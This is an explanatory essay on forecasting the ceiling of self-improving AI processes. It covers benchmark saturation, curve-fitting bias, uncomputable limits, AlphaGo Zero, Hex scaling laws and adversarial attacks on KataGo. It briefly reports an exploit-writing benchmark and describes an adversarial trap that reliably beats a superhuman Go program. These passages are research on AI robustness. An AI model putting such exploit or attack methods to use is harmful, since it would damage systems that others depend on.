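# Predicting the ceiling of a self-improving AI process, and how to reason when it is unknown

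## What is the ceiling of a self-improving process?

In iterative self-improvement, a system's output at one round helps produce a better system at the next. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself, a language model can train on the best of its own answers, and AI systems can do part of the research that leads to their successors. Such processes often improve quickly and then slow down. The ceiling, or asymptote, is the level that a process approaches but does not pass, however long it runs under stated conditions. Much of the disagreement about the future of AI comes from different assumptions about this ceiling. People who expect AI to outperform the best humans soon assume it is above human ability, at least in the domains they have in mind, while people who expect progress to stall assume it is lower. Nobody can observe the ceiling directly while the process is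 running, so both sides have to infer it from the rounds so far.

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 40 points on a test, then 60 after one round of self-improvement, then 70, then 75. Each gain (20, 10, 5) is half the one before. If the halving continues, the remaining gains (2.5, 1.25 and so on) add up to 5, so the score approaches 80 but never reaches it. After n rounds, the score is 80 − 40 × (1/2)ⁿ. The ceiling of 80 depends on both the observed scores and the assumption that gains will keep halving.

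In current AI, the system in the loop is usually a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. It writes whole answers by predicting one fragment after another. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a system makes attempts, a verifier scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a program, a person or the model itself. In one such loop, the model writes a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem, the verifier picks out the correct ones, the model trains on those, and the improved model writes the next hundred.

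### Four ceilings

People use "the ceiling" for at least four different things, and an argument about AI can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

The ceiling of a measure is the highest score a test allows. That score is only loosely tied to ability, as FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, most written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks on the work. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch once wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) put the best model at 6.3% a few days after the launch, which would be three problems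 out of 48. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the company's new model.

The scores at the two ends of that climb are not directly comparable, because the problem set changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original set of 50 problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 43. A flawless mathematician would therefore probably have scored below 100% on the original version, and for most of a year nobody knew by how much. There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. That access does not seem to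 have helped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch scored at 25% on those 28 problems and 55% on the ones it withholds from OpenAI.

These doubts matter more for how steep the climb was than for what happened at the top. Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, Epoch declared the tier saturated, and after that Tier 4 could measure almost no further improvement. The same model still had plenty of room to improve on a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four systems resolved none. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress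 in mathematics* released more new results by an internal model on open problems.

A full score can also overstate a system's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws might have affected the result, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Some of the gap may come from harder material and some from familiarity with the older flaws, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

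The ceiling of a recipe is the level that a training process approaches while its model size, data, feedback and algorithm stay fixed. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their language model counts words in a sample of text to learn how often each possible next word follows a given context. The first version uses only human text. Each later version uses a new sample that mixes fresh human text with the previous version's output. Bakshi and Chakraborty define the error as the expected squared distance between the learned frequencies and the true ones. If the sample size stays the same every round, no later version has a lower error than the first, however many rounds go by. If the sample size grows without limit and the human share never drops below some fixed minimum, the error falls to zero, so the limit in the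 first case came from the fixed sample size.

Finished models have a similar kind of limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* started from the 57% of problems that models had already solved, allowed for errors in a tenth of the set, and judged another 20% likely out of reach. This is a reasonable estimate for the models of that date, but it isn't a limit on AI, because later models are built differently.

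Some tasks limit how well any process can perform. In noughts and crosses, perfect play guarantees at least a draw, and no amount of training can guarantee more. Chess and Go also have a perfect strategy, but nobody knows what it is, so a program that learns by self-play can reach the limit of its training method while still far from perfect play. The word-counting model's task has a ceiling too, which is to imitate the human text with zero error. The ceiling of a task like "discover new mathematics" is much less clear.

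A process can also change its own recipe, as AI systems might do when they carry out AI research. Each recipe has a ceiling, but the process can switch to another recipe before reaching it, for example by enlarging the sample or finding a better verifier. Any ceiling on the whole process comes from things it cannot change, such as the supply of energy, or from a shortage of better recipes. Physical limits presumably impose some such ceiling, but it may lie far from the range that people argue about, so a good estimate of one recipe's ceiling can be a poor forecast for the whole process.

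### Slowing, stopping and running away

A self-improving loop may not improve at all. Bakshi and Chakraborty distinguish three outcomes for their loop: the error can vanish, end at or below roughly its starting level, or end higher, which they call collapse. In terms of ability, these correspond to continued gain, levelling off and decline. "Collapse" sounds more final than their definition, which includes a mild worsening that then holds steady forever. A declining process can also have an asymptote, which ability approaches from above.

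A plateau is a run of past rounds with no measured progress, whereas a ceiling limits all future rounds. A process can therefore plateau without being near a ceiling. The test may be saturated, as Tier 4 now is, so it can't register further improvement. Or one method may have stopped producing gains before the next has started to. Progress in a field with many methods may well follow a series of S-shaped curves, with several flat stretches that will each look like the end of progress while they last.

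Slowing progress is even weaker evidence of a ceiling. Suppose that a score has no maximum, starts at 40 in the first round, and rises by 10 points every time the number of rounds doubles, so it reaches 50 at round 2, 60 at round 4, and 70 at round 8. By round 1,000, the next round adds only about 0.014 points, and the line looks flat on a chart. But this growth is logarithmic, so the score will eventually pass any level, though it takes 65,536 rounds to reach 200. For a developer with a fixed budget, logarithmic growth may be no different in practice from a true ceiling. The difference matters when the budget grows or the rounds get cheaper, and both have happened often in computing.

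Two other curves turn up in almost every argument about AI progress. In exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage in each period, so that it doubles at regular intervals, and nothing in the equation ever slows it. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts in much the same way, then slows and levels off. In the best-known sigmoid, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

g × x × (1 − x/K),

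where x is the current level, K the ceiling and g a constant. The bracket is the damping term. When x is 1% of the ceiling the bracket equals 0.99 and the curve is very nearly exponential. When x is half the ceiling it equals 0.5; this is the inflection point, where growth in absolute terms is fastest and begins to slow. At 90% of the ceiling only a tenth of the original push is left. The test scores of 40, 60, 70 and 75 slow down from the first round, so they resemble the upper part of an S-curve and contain no trace of a lower part.

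The asymptotes so far have been horizontal, each marking a level on the chart. An equation can also have a vertical asymptote, which marks a date. If a population doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then 10, then 5, and so on, the waiting times add up to 80 years, by the same sum that limited the test score to 80 points. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before year 80. This kind of faster-than-exponential growth is called hyperbolic.

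Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published such a forecast, *Doomsday*, in *Science* in 1960. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and found that the population "will approach infinity" on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Time magazine reported that he did not really believe the prediction. But according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev told an Austrian news agency that the curve agrees exceptionally well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. It also did better than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population began to fall behind it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Tiroler Tageszeitung also reports the economist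 Javier Birchenall's view that the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing demographic pattern as a universal law.

A vertical asymptote is therefore a sign that an equation will stop describing its subject before the asymptote's date. It does not indicate the level at which the real process will settle. Three and a half centuries of close fit did not indicate that level either, because nothing in the equation represented the later fall in birth rates.

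### What "known in advance" can mean

The strongest sense is an exact value. In the word-counting loop, if the sample size n and the human share α stay the same in every round, Bakshi and Chakraborty show that the error ends at

E / (1 − ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)²),

where E is the error of the first version. For a large sample that is half human, the final error is about 1.33 times E. With one tenth human text it is about 5.3 times E, and with none it is n times E, which for a large sample is ruinous. Anyone can work out these multiples before the loop has run a single round. The price is complete knowledge of the recipe, and a model simple enough for the algebra to go through.

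If the human share varies from round to round and is known only to stay at or above α, the same formula gives the worst case instead of an exact value, and the final error lies between E and that figure. The range is narrow for a minimum share of one half, but for a minimum of one tenth it runs from E, meaning no harm, to five times E. A bound can be true but nearly useless, like the statement that no score will exceed 100%. The level a process has already reached is always a lower bound on its ceiling.

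In the weakest sense, a prediction of the ceiling is a probability distribution, which lists possible ceilings and gives each a probability. This is usually the only kind of prediction available for a process that rewrites its own recipe. Suppose a forecaster has seen the scores 40, 60, 70 and 75 and is not sure that the gains will keep halving. She gives a 60% probability to continued halving, 30% to each gain being 0.6 of the last from now on, and 10% to a ratio of 0.8. The corresponding ceilings are 80, 82.5 and 95. She can't name a single ceiling, but she can say there is a one in ten chance that it lies above 90, which is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for more rounds. Her list is incomplete, because it omits the logarithm and every other curve on which the gains shrink forever without adding up to a finite sum.

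## How much does early progress reveal about the ceiling?

How much early progress reveals about the ceiling depends mostly on whether the process has begun to slow down. Once the gains are shrinking, the way they shrink gives a rough idea of where they will stop. While the gains are still growing, the scores contain very little or no information about the ceiling.

### When the gains are shrinking

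We can estimate the ceiling from three scores if we assume that each gain is a constant fraction, q, of the one before. The gains still to come then add up to the latest gain times q/(1 − q). For scores of 40, 60 and 70, q is 1/2 and the ceiling is 80, as before.

A small error in one score can make the estimate useless. If the third score is 72, the gains are 20 and 12, q is 0.6, and the estimated ceiling is 90. If it is 75, q is 0.75 and the estimate is 120, which is impossible on a 100-point test. An error in the other direction changes the estimate less, and a third score of 65 gives about 67. The effects differ because the formula divides by 1 − q, so the estimate rises faster and faster as q approaches 1. A third score of 80 would make the two gains equal, and the formula would then give no ceiling.

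Errors of this size are common. Suppose a system would get 70% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, its score will vary by chance, falling between about 61% and 79% in 95 tests out of 100. With 10,000 questions, the range narrows to between 69.1% and 70.9%, but the estimated ceiling could still be anywhere from 77% to 84%, even if the first two scores were exactly right.

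Waiting for another round doesn't necessarily help, because later gains are smaller and an error of the same size distorts them more. Suppose the fourth score should be 75 but comes out at 77. From the last three scores (60, 70 and 77), the formula gives a ceiling of 93. It is better to use all the data. A least-squares fit of the same kind of curve to all four scores gives a ceiling of about 85.

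The arithmetic also gives an upper bound under a weaker assumption. If we know that each future gain will be at most q times the one before it, the total gain still to come is at most q/(1 − q) times the latest one. This bound holds even if the gains shrink unevenly or faster than q requires. After a gain of 10 points, at most 10 more remain if q is 0.5, at most 40 if q is 0.8, and at most 90 if q is 0.9.

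The hard part is knowing q, though it sometimes follows from the recipe. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's word-counting loop, each change in the error is ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)² times the last, or about a quarter when the sample is large and half human, so the final error has an exact formula. Past scores alone can't establish q, however precise they are. Scores of 40, 60 and 70 fit a ceiling of 80 if each gain is half the last, but they also fit a process with no ceiling, in which the gains are 20, 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 and so on. The next two scores would then be 76.7 and 81.7, and on a scale without a maximum the score would eventually pass any level, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Every gain is smaller than the last, but the ratio between successive gains rises from 0.5 towards 1 and eventually exceeds any q below 1.

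### When growth is still accelerating

The usual starting point for a process that is still speeding up is the logistic curve, which grows at the rate g × x × (1 − x/K), where x is the current level and K is the ceiling. Suppose x starts at 1 and at first doubles with every step. The table compares ceilings of 100 and 1,000 with plain doubling, which has no ceiling.

| Step | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
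|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 32 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 60.2 | 64 |

A process with a ceiling of 1,000 is 6% ahead of one with a ceiling of 100 at step 3, 13% ahead at step 4 and 27% ahead at step 5. If measurements can be off by 10%, a forecaster can't tell the two ceilings apart until about step 4. This is because the damping term, 1 − x/K, is similar for both early on. At a level of x = 7.5, it is 0.925 for a ceiling of K = 100 and 0.9925 for K = 1,000, so the growth rates differ by about 7%.

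Even this comparison makes the task look too easy, because it assumes that she knows g, the initial growth rate. In practice she has to estimate it from the same few points, and a process with a high ceiling and slightly slower initial growth looks much like one with a low ceiling. If the process with a ceiling of 1,000 initially grows by a factor of 1.94 per step instead of 2, its levels stay within 10% of those in the first column through step 5, and the gap then jumps to 29% at step 6. By step 5, the process with the lower ceiling is already about a quarter of the way to that ceiling.

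Biologists have studied this problem in detail because populations and tissues often grow in S-curves. A quantity is identifiable if the available data can determine it, given the assumed model. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) uses 22 simulated observations from the first five days of growth, which identify the growth rate of a logistic curve but not its ceiling. It also considers two more detailed growth models, whose extra quantities can't be identified either, so a more realistic equation doesn't make up for limited data. Data that extend into the middle of the curve help only a little. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), such data make the ceiling identifiable in the strict sense, but the range of plausible values is still extremely wide.

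A simple simulation shows how long the ceiling stays uncertain. It takes points from a known S-curve, adds a random error to each, and refits the curve whenever a new point arrives. The fitted ceiling can be very wrong during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, even with more than 40 points. It may settle near the true value only when the points begin to level off. These conditions are ideal because the points come from an S-curve of the assumed form.

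### Curves that perfect data cannot separate

If a process is exactly logistic, three exact measurements, even early ones, determine its growth rate, ceiling and starting level. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that we often have no reason to expect the logistic formula to hold. The formula assumes that damping increases in exact proportion to the level. An epidemic, for example, would follow it if everyone mixed at random, but real people don't.

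They therefore replace 1 − x/K with a general damping function, H(x), which starts at 1 when the level is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. One of their examples is

H(x) = min(1, 2 − 2x/K).

Here growth is purely exponential until the level reaches half the ceiling, whatever the ceiling is. H then falls linearly, reaching zero at the ceiling. Processes with ceilings of 1 and 5 are therefore identical until they reach 0.5, and could not be distinguished up to that level even with unlimited exact measurements.

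Reaching the inflection point isn't enough to determine the ceiling either. Doubling the level at that point gives the ceiling of a logistic curve, but not necessarily of other curves. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that coincide up to an inflection point at 0.5 and differ only in how steeply damping increases afterwards. The slopes they give imply ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, so doubling would give the right answer for only the first.

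A process with an ordinary mechanism can behave like these formulas. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with two groups, A (10% of people) and B (90%). In the first epidemic, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the second, 10% of group A and nobody in group B is immune, but members of group B take ten days to become infectious. Only a quarter of the population can catch the disease in the first epidemic, against 99% in the second, yet the case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days before they diverge sharply. During those 18 days, a forecaster with only the case counts would have to make the same prediction for both.

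The epidemic ceilings depend mainly on group B, which barely affects the early counts. Something similar could happen when a language model trains on its own solutions to math problems. The early gains may come mostly from problems it could already almost solve, while the ceiling depends on harder problems that have contributed nothing yet.

Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and colleagues showing that early values of a logistic curve depend on its growth rate and hardly at all on its ceiling. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. A forecaster therefore learns the ceiling mostly from data that arrive when much of the growth is over.

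### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Fitted ceilings tend to be too low, so averaging many of them doesn't remove the error. Sandberg and colleagues simulated another epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case counts as the epidemic progressed. Until the true inflection point, around day 20, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, so each forecast showed growth about to slow. Since a logistic curve levels off at twice its level at the inflection point, the fitted ceiling also tended towards about twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling was.

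Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reported the same bias after fitting, by his own count, between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data over 22 years. He found that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. This bias affects any attempt to fit an S-curve to AI progress, including a Wharton fit to time horizons (the length of task that AI systems can complete).

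Predictions of peak oil show how persistent the error can be. The usual method assumes that yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve. Total extraction then follows an S-curve, whose inflection point is the peak year and whose ceiling is the total recoverable oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, but world production kept rising well past 2000, while forecasters kept saying its peak was near. Some of them didn't fit an S-curve directly, as Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge, so not every failed forecast is evidence against the method. But the forecasts failed repeatedly even though oil should have been a favourable case, with plenty of data and a finite amount in the ground.

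Forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic failed much faster. In July 2020 Wang and colleagues forecast that the world would see 14.12 million infections in total, with a peak in late October. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about the forecast the following year, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. Fits to the early Chinese outbreaks had worked well, but the data for those already included the end of each curve. A close fit to the past is weak evidence for a forecast because curves with very different ceilings can fit the same past equally well. In 1998 Meade and Islam simulated data sets from known processes and found that the quality of the fit was a poor guide to which model was right.

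Modis was more optimistic about careful fitting. In a study of 40,000 simulated fits, he and Debecker found that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The result is useful for a process already known to be logistic, but a forecaster can't tell whether her data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. If the fit puts the ceiling too low, she will overestimate how much of the curve she has seen and trust the result too much.

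Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, an error within the range that his tables allow. His forecasts for Microsoft show a more serious problem with the method. He fitted one S-curve to quarterly revenue, which suits a company that will last, and it predicted that revenue would level off. He fitted another to cumulative revenue, which suits a passing phenomenon, and it predicted that quarterly revenue would rise and then fall away. The two forecasts were dramatically different, and the fitting procedure gave no basis for choosing between them. In 2007 Modis favoured the second, unless Microsoft changed so much that it became in effect a different kind of company. Its revenue has since grown several times over. Cloud computing arguably did change Microsoft that much, but nobody could have predicted this from the revenue data available in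 2007.

Modis had an answer to the objection that a new invention could always break the curve. When marketing managers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often this had happened during the period of the data. They always said "many times". Such launches were therefore already part of the trend, and only a new kind of event would be a reason to doubt the forecast. This reply has some force for AI, where new training methods have arrived throughout the period the charts cover. But it supports extending a trend for a while more than it supports any particular ceiling, because further inventions could keep raising the level at which growth stops.

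### Finding the ceiling somewhere else

Sandberg and colleagues mainly recommend learning as much as possible about the mechanism that produces an S-curve. They also mention the option of not using S-curves for forecasting at all, but they think it is impractical because governments and companies have to act before the evidence is conclusive.

A small experiment tested whether knowing the growth rate helps to estimate the ceiling. The researchers took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and drew five noisy points from before the inflection point. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of possibilities and shifts weight towards those that fit the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. Knowing the growth rate therefore seems to reduce the bias, but its effect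 on accuracy is less clear. The starting range ran from 0 to 2, so its midpoint was the true ceiling, and guessing the midpoint without using the data would have been more accurate on average than either method. Supplying the growth rate also increased the spread of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which was larger than the true level at each of the first three points.

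Knowing the shape of the curve also helps. If growth slows down in the mirror image of the way it sped up, a forecaster can work out the second half of the curve from the first once growth has passed the inflection point. This doesn't work before then, and the forecaster needs evidence from outside the data that the curve is symmetric.

Independent evidence about the ceiling itself is the most valuable. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains. In the simplest models, it starts to shrink once P × (1 − 1/R₀) people have caught the disease, where P is the population and R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. This is a third of the population if R₀ is 1.5, and two thirds if it is 3. Sandberg and colleagues use the formula to estimate the ceiling, although a real epidemic overshoots this estimate because people keep catching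 the disease while the epidemic declines. They also warn that estimates of R₀ are least reliable early on, when a forecast would be most useful. For self-improving programs, this kind of independent evidence is available mainly in simple cases such as noughts and crosses.

Early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, and a forecaster with no outside knowledge can at least correct for that. Modis fitted the data several times with different weights on the points and kept the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that gave most weight to recent data. He added that the choice should be "within reason", which leaves a lot to judgement. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one.

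That is a sensible precaution against noise, but it isn't always safe, because the error also depends on when damping sets in. A logistic fit assumes that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises, and it puts the ceiling where that line reaches zero. If the true ceiling is 100 and damping starts early, the growth rate might be down to 90%, 80% and 70% of its initial value at levels of 1, 4 and 9. A straight line through the first and last of these points reaches zero at 37, which is far too low. If damping starts late, the growth rate might still be at 99%, 96% and 91% of its initial value at levels of 10, 20 and 30. The line through the first and last points then reaches zero at about 258, which is far too high. Sandberg and colleagues allow for an exception, reading the estimate as an upper bound when damping sets in early, but at least on clean data like these,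 the estimate is too high when damping sets in late.

Choosing a different curve can therefore change the predicted ceiling as much as new data would, so different curves fitted to the same AI training run can give different ceilings. The error margin of a single curve doesn't include this uncertainty. A forecaster can account for it better by fitting several curves with different kinds of damping and reporting how far apart their ceilings are.

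### Ceilings that no program can compute

Better measurements would reduce the noise, and a better theory might supply the damping function, but some ceilings would still be unpredictable. A theorem of mathematical logic shows that this is true even for processes that follow fixed rules and involve no noise.

A bounded, increasing sequence may have no computable limit even when a program can generate the sequence. Alan Turing remarked on this in 1936, according to Avigad and Brattka's *Computability and analysis* (2012), and Ernst Specker constructed an example in 1949. In one version, we number all possible computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run them side by side, a step at a time. Some will eventually finish and others will run forever. The score starts at 0, and whenever program number i finishes, we add 1/2ⁱ. The score never falls, and it can't exceed 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8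 + … adds up to 1. It must therefore approach some limit, and an ordinary computer can generate as many of the scores as we like.

Suppose some program could compute the limit to any accuracy we asked for. We could use it to find out whether program 10, say, ever finishes. We would let the process run until the score was less than 1/2¹⁰ below the limit. If program 10 had not finished by then, it never would, because its contribution would push the score past the limit. The same method would work for every other program. But Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. So no program can compute the limit of Specker's sequence to whatever accuracy we ask for.

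Guessing doesn't help either. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) describes a stronger result from the same paper by Specker: for any number a program can compute, the sequence eventually stays at least some fixed distance away from it. So no such number can be the exact ceiling.

To compute the limit, a forecaster needs a computable bound on the remaining gain, such as a known q provides. We could then run the process until the remaining gain was smaller than the accuracy we wanted, and read off the answer. Slow progress doesn't by itself rule this out. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007) explain in *Local stability of ergodic averages* that a sequence can approach its limit extremely slowly and still be predictable. But no program can supply such a bound for Specker's sequence, because that would make its limit computable. This is the most extreme form of the earlier problem of knowing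 q.

Even when a process has a simple limit, the time it takes to settle near that limit can be uncomputable. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) gives the example of a sequence that approaches 0 with jumps, for which no program can compute how long we must wait for it to stay within a given distance of 0. But if a process only rises and we know its ceiling, we can run it and see when it comes within any chosen distance of that ceiling.

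Avigad and colleagues also study what we can learn about a process when its limit can't be computed. Their theorems concern averages over time in a general class of mathematical systems, but the same idea applies to a score between 0 and 100 that never falls. If we divide the future rounds into consecutive stretches of any length, at most 100 stretches can add a full point or more, so at least one of the first 101 must add less than a point. A program can find such a stretch by running the process and checking, even when no program can compute the ceiling. Every process of this kind will have a long plateau, so a plateau doesn't show that the process is near its limit.

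Specker's theorem shows that no method can compute the ceiling of every rising, bounded process. No method can give even a rough estimate that is reliable in every case. Suppose a process scores 40 in every round until some chosen program finishes, and 90 in every round after that. A method that could always tell whether the ceiling of such a process is 40 or 90 could also tell whether any given program finishes, which no method can do.

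However, a forecaster usually cares about one process, and may be able to find or bound its ceiling despite the theorem. The ceiling is plainly 90 if the chosen program prints a single word and stops, and 40 if it repeats one instruction forever. We can sometimes lower the upper bound even for Specker's own sequence. If program 3 is an obvious endless loop, its 1/8 will never be added, so the limit is at most 7/8. To use Specker's theorem against a particular forecast, someone would have to show that the process contains an undecidable problem and that the problem affects the ceiling enough to matter.

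### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Research can stall like the process that stays at 40 until a program finishes, because further progress may depend on a discovery, and nobody knows beforehand whether or when it will come. The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that we cannot predict this growth by scientific methods because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that we cannot predict the future course of history.

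The middle step is almost a truth of logic. If we could write down tomorrow's discovery and the grounds for believing it, we would have made the discovery today. Popper also thought that no predictor, human or mechanical, could use scientific methods to work out its own future results before reaching them. If AI systems come to do most AI research, neither they nor their developers will be able to list the methods that the systems have yet to find.

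Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that some discovery will happen or how far a measured level will have risen by a certain date. In 1975 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double about every two years. The trend roughly held for decades, although nobody in 1975 could have described the manufacturing methods that later kept it going. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

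Forecasts of a level still depend on future discoveries, even if they don't describe them. US oil production declined for decades after 1970, much as Hubbert had expected, until hydraulic fracturing and horizontal drilling took it past its old record. A forecaster in 1956 could have noticed that drilling methods had been improving for a century and left some probability for a second rise, even though she could not have been expected to work out how companies would extract oil from shale on that scale.

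## When has a ceiling been predicted from early training?

Hubbert's forecast for US oil production held until drilling companies changed their methods. AI developers can prevent such a change during a training run by keeping the recipe fixed, and they can measure progress as often as they like. A ceiling should be easiest to predict from early progress under these conditions. Some forecasts have succeeded, but they were made later in training than most people would call "early".

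### Self-play in Go

A program that learns by self-play has an opponent that improves as fast as it does. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used self-play to come close to the best human players in the early 1990s. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the most famous later example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules and began by playing random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used these suggestions to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the network was trained on the search's moves and the results of the games. The improved network then made later searches better.

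DeepMind tracked progress with Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula gives her an expected share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points in their games. This is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. Only the gaps matter, and the scale has no maximum. A player who wins every game has no finite rating on the strength of those games alone. An Elo rating therefore doesn't tell us how far a player is from perfect play.

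The first AlphaGo Zero network had 20 blocks of layers and trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and at the end of training it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. By then its learning curve had become much flatter, at a rating somewhere above 4,000, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind then trained a 40-block network for 40 days on 29 million games, and it reached 5,185. This network beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Master was rated 4,858, and the Elo formula predicts 87 wins in 100 games for that difference in rating.

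Nobody could have predicted 5,185 from the smaller network's three-day run, because that run contained no information about what a deeper network could do. An S-curve fitted to it would have put the ceiling a little above where the run ended. That may have been about right for that network, but a forecaster who took it as the limit of self-play in Go would have been several hundred points too low. We can't say how much of the difference came from the size of the network, because the second run was also 13 times as long.

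### Small boards and large boards

A forecaster needs results from networks of several sizes to predict what a larger one will do. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones collected such results for Hex, a simpler game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained networks of many sizes by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. For each board size, he found the best rating any network achieved with a given amount of computation.

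The resulting curves all had the same shape. With very little computation, the programs played no better than chance. Then their ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, until they levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7, so perfect play on a 9×9 board would take about 7³, or 343, times as much computation as on a 6×6 board. It also put random play another 500 points below perfect play. Because these changes were regular, Jones could fit the pattern on small boards and predict the curve for a larger one, and his predictions improved quickly as he added more board sizes to the fit.

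Jones could measure every rating as a distance from perfect play, because an existing program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Go programmers have no such program to compare with. The upper limit in his fit was therefore fixed rather than estimated from the curves. He predicted how much computation it would take to reach a known ceiling, which is easier than finding an unknown one. Without MoHex, he could not have told whether a flat curve meant perfect play or only the limit of his training method. The same rule implies that an 11×11 board would take 49 times as much computation as a 9×9 board, but a flat curve there would be ambiguous because there is no perfect player to compare with.

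### A very high rating can hide large weaknesses

KataGo, a free Go program that also learned by self-play, is rated far above any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. Its main method is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer.

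The Elo formula treats strength as a single number, so it can't describe a case where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The results also show that KataGo is far from perfect in some positions, since a perfect player never loses a game it could have won. Its rating didn't reveal this because its usual opponents, including itself, didn't steer games towards those positions. A flat self-play rating therefore shows only that the program has stopped finding ways to beat the opponents it meets, not that its play is nearly perfect.

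The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. One adversary won 91% of its games against a KataGo network that had trained on the hand-made examples. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one.

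### A forecast for a language model

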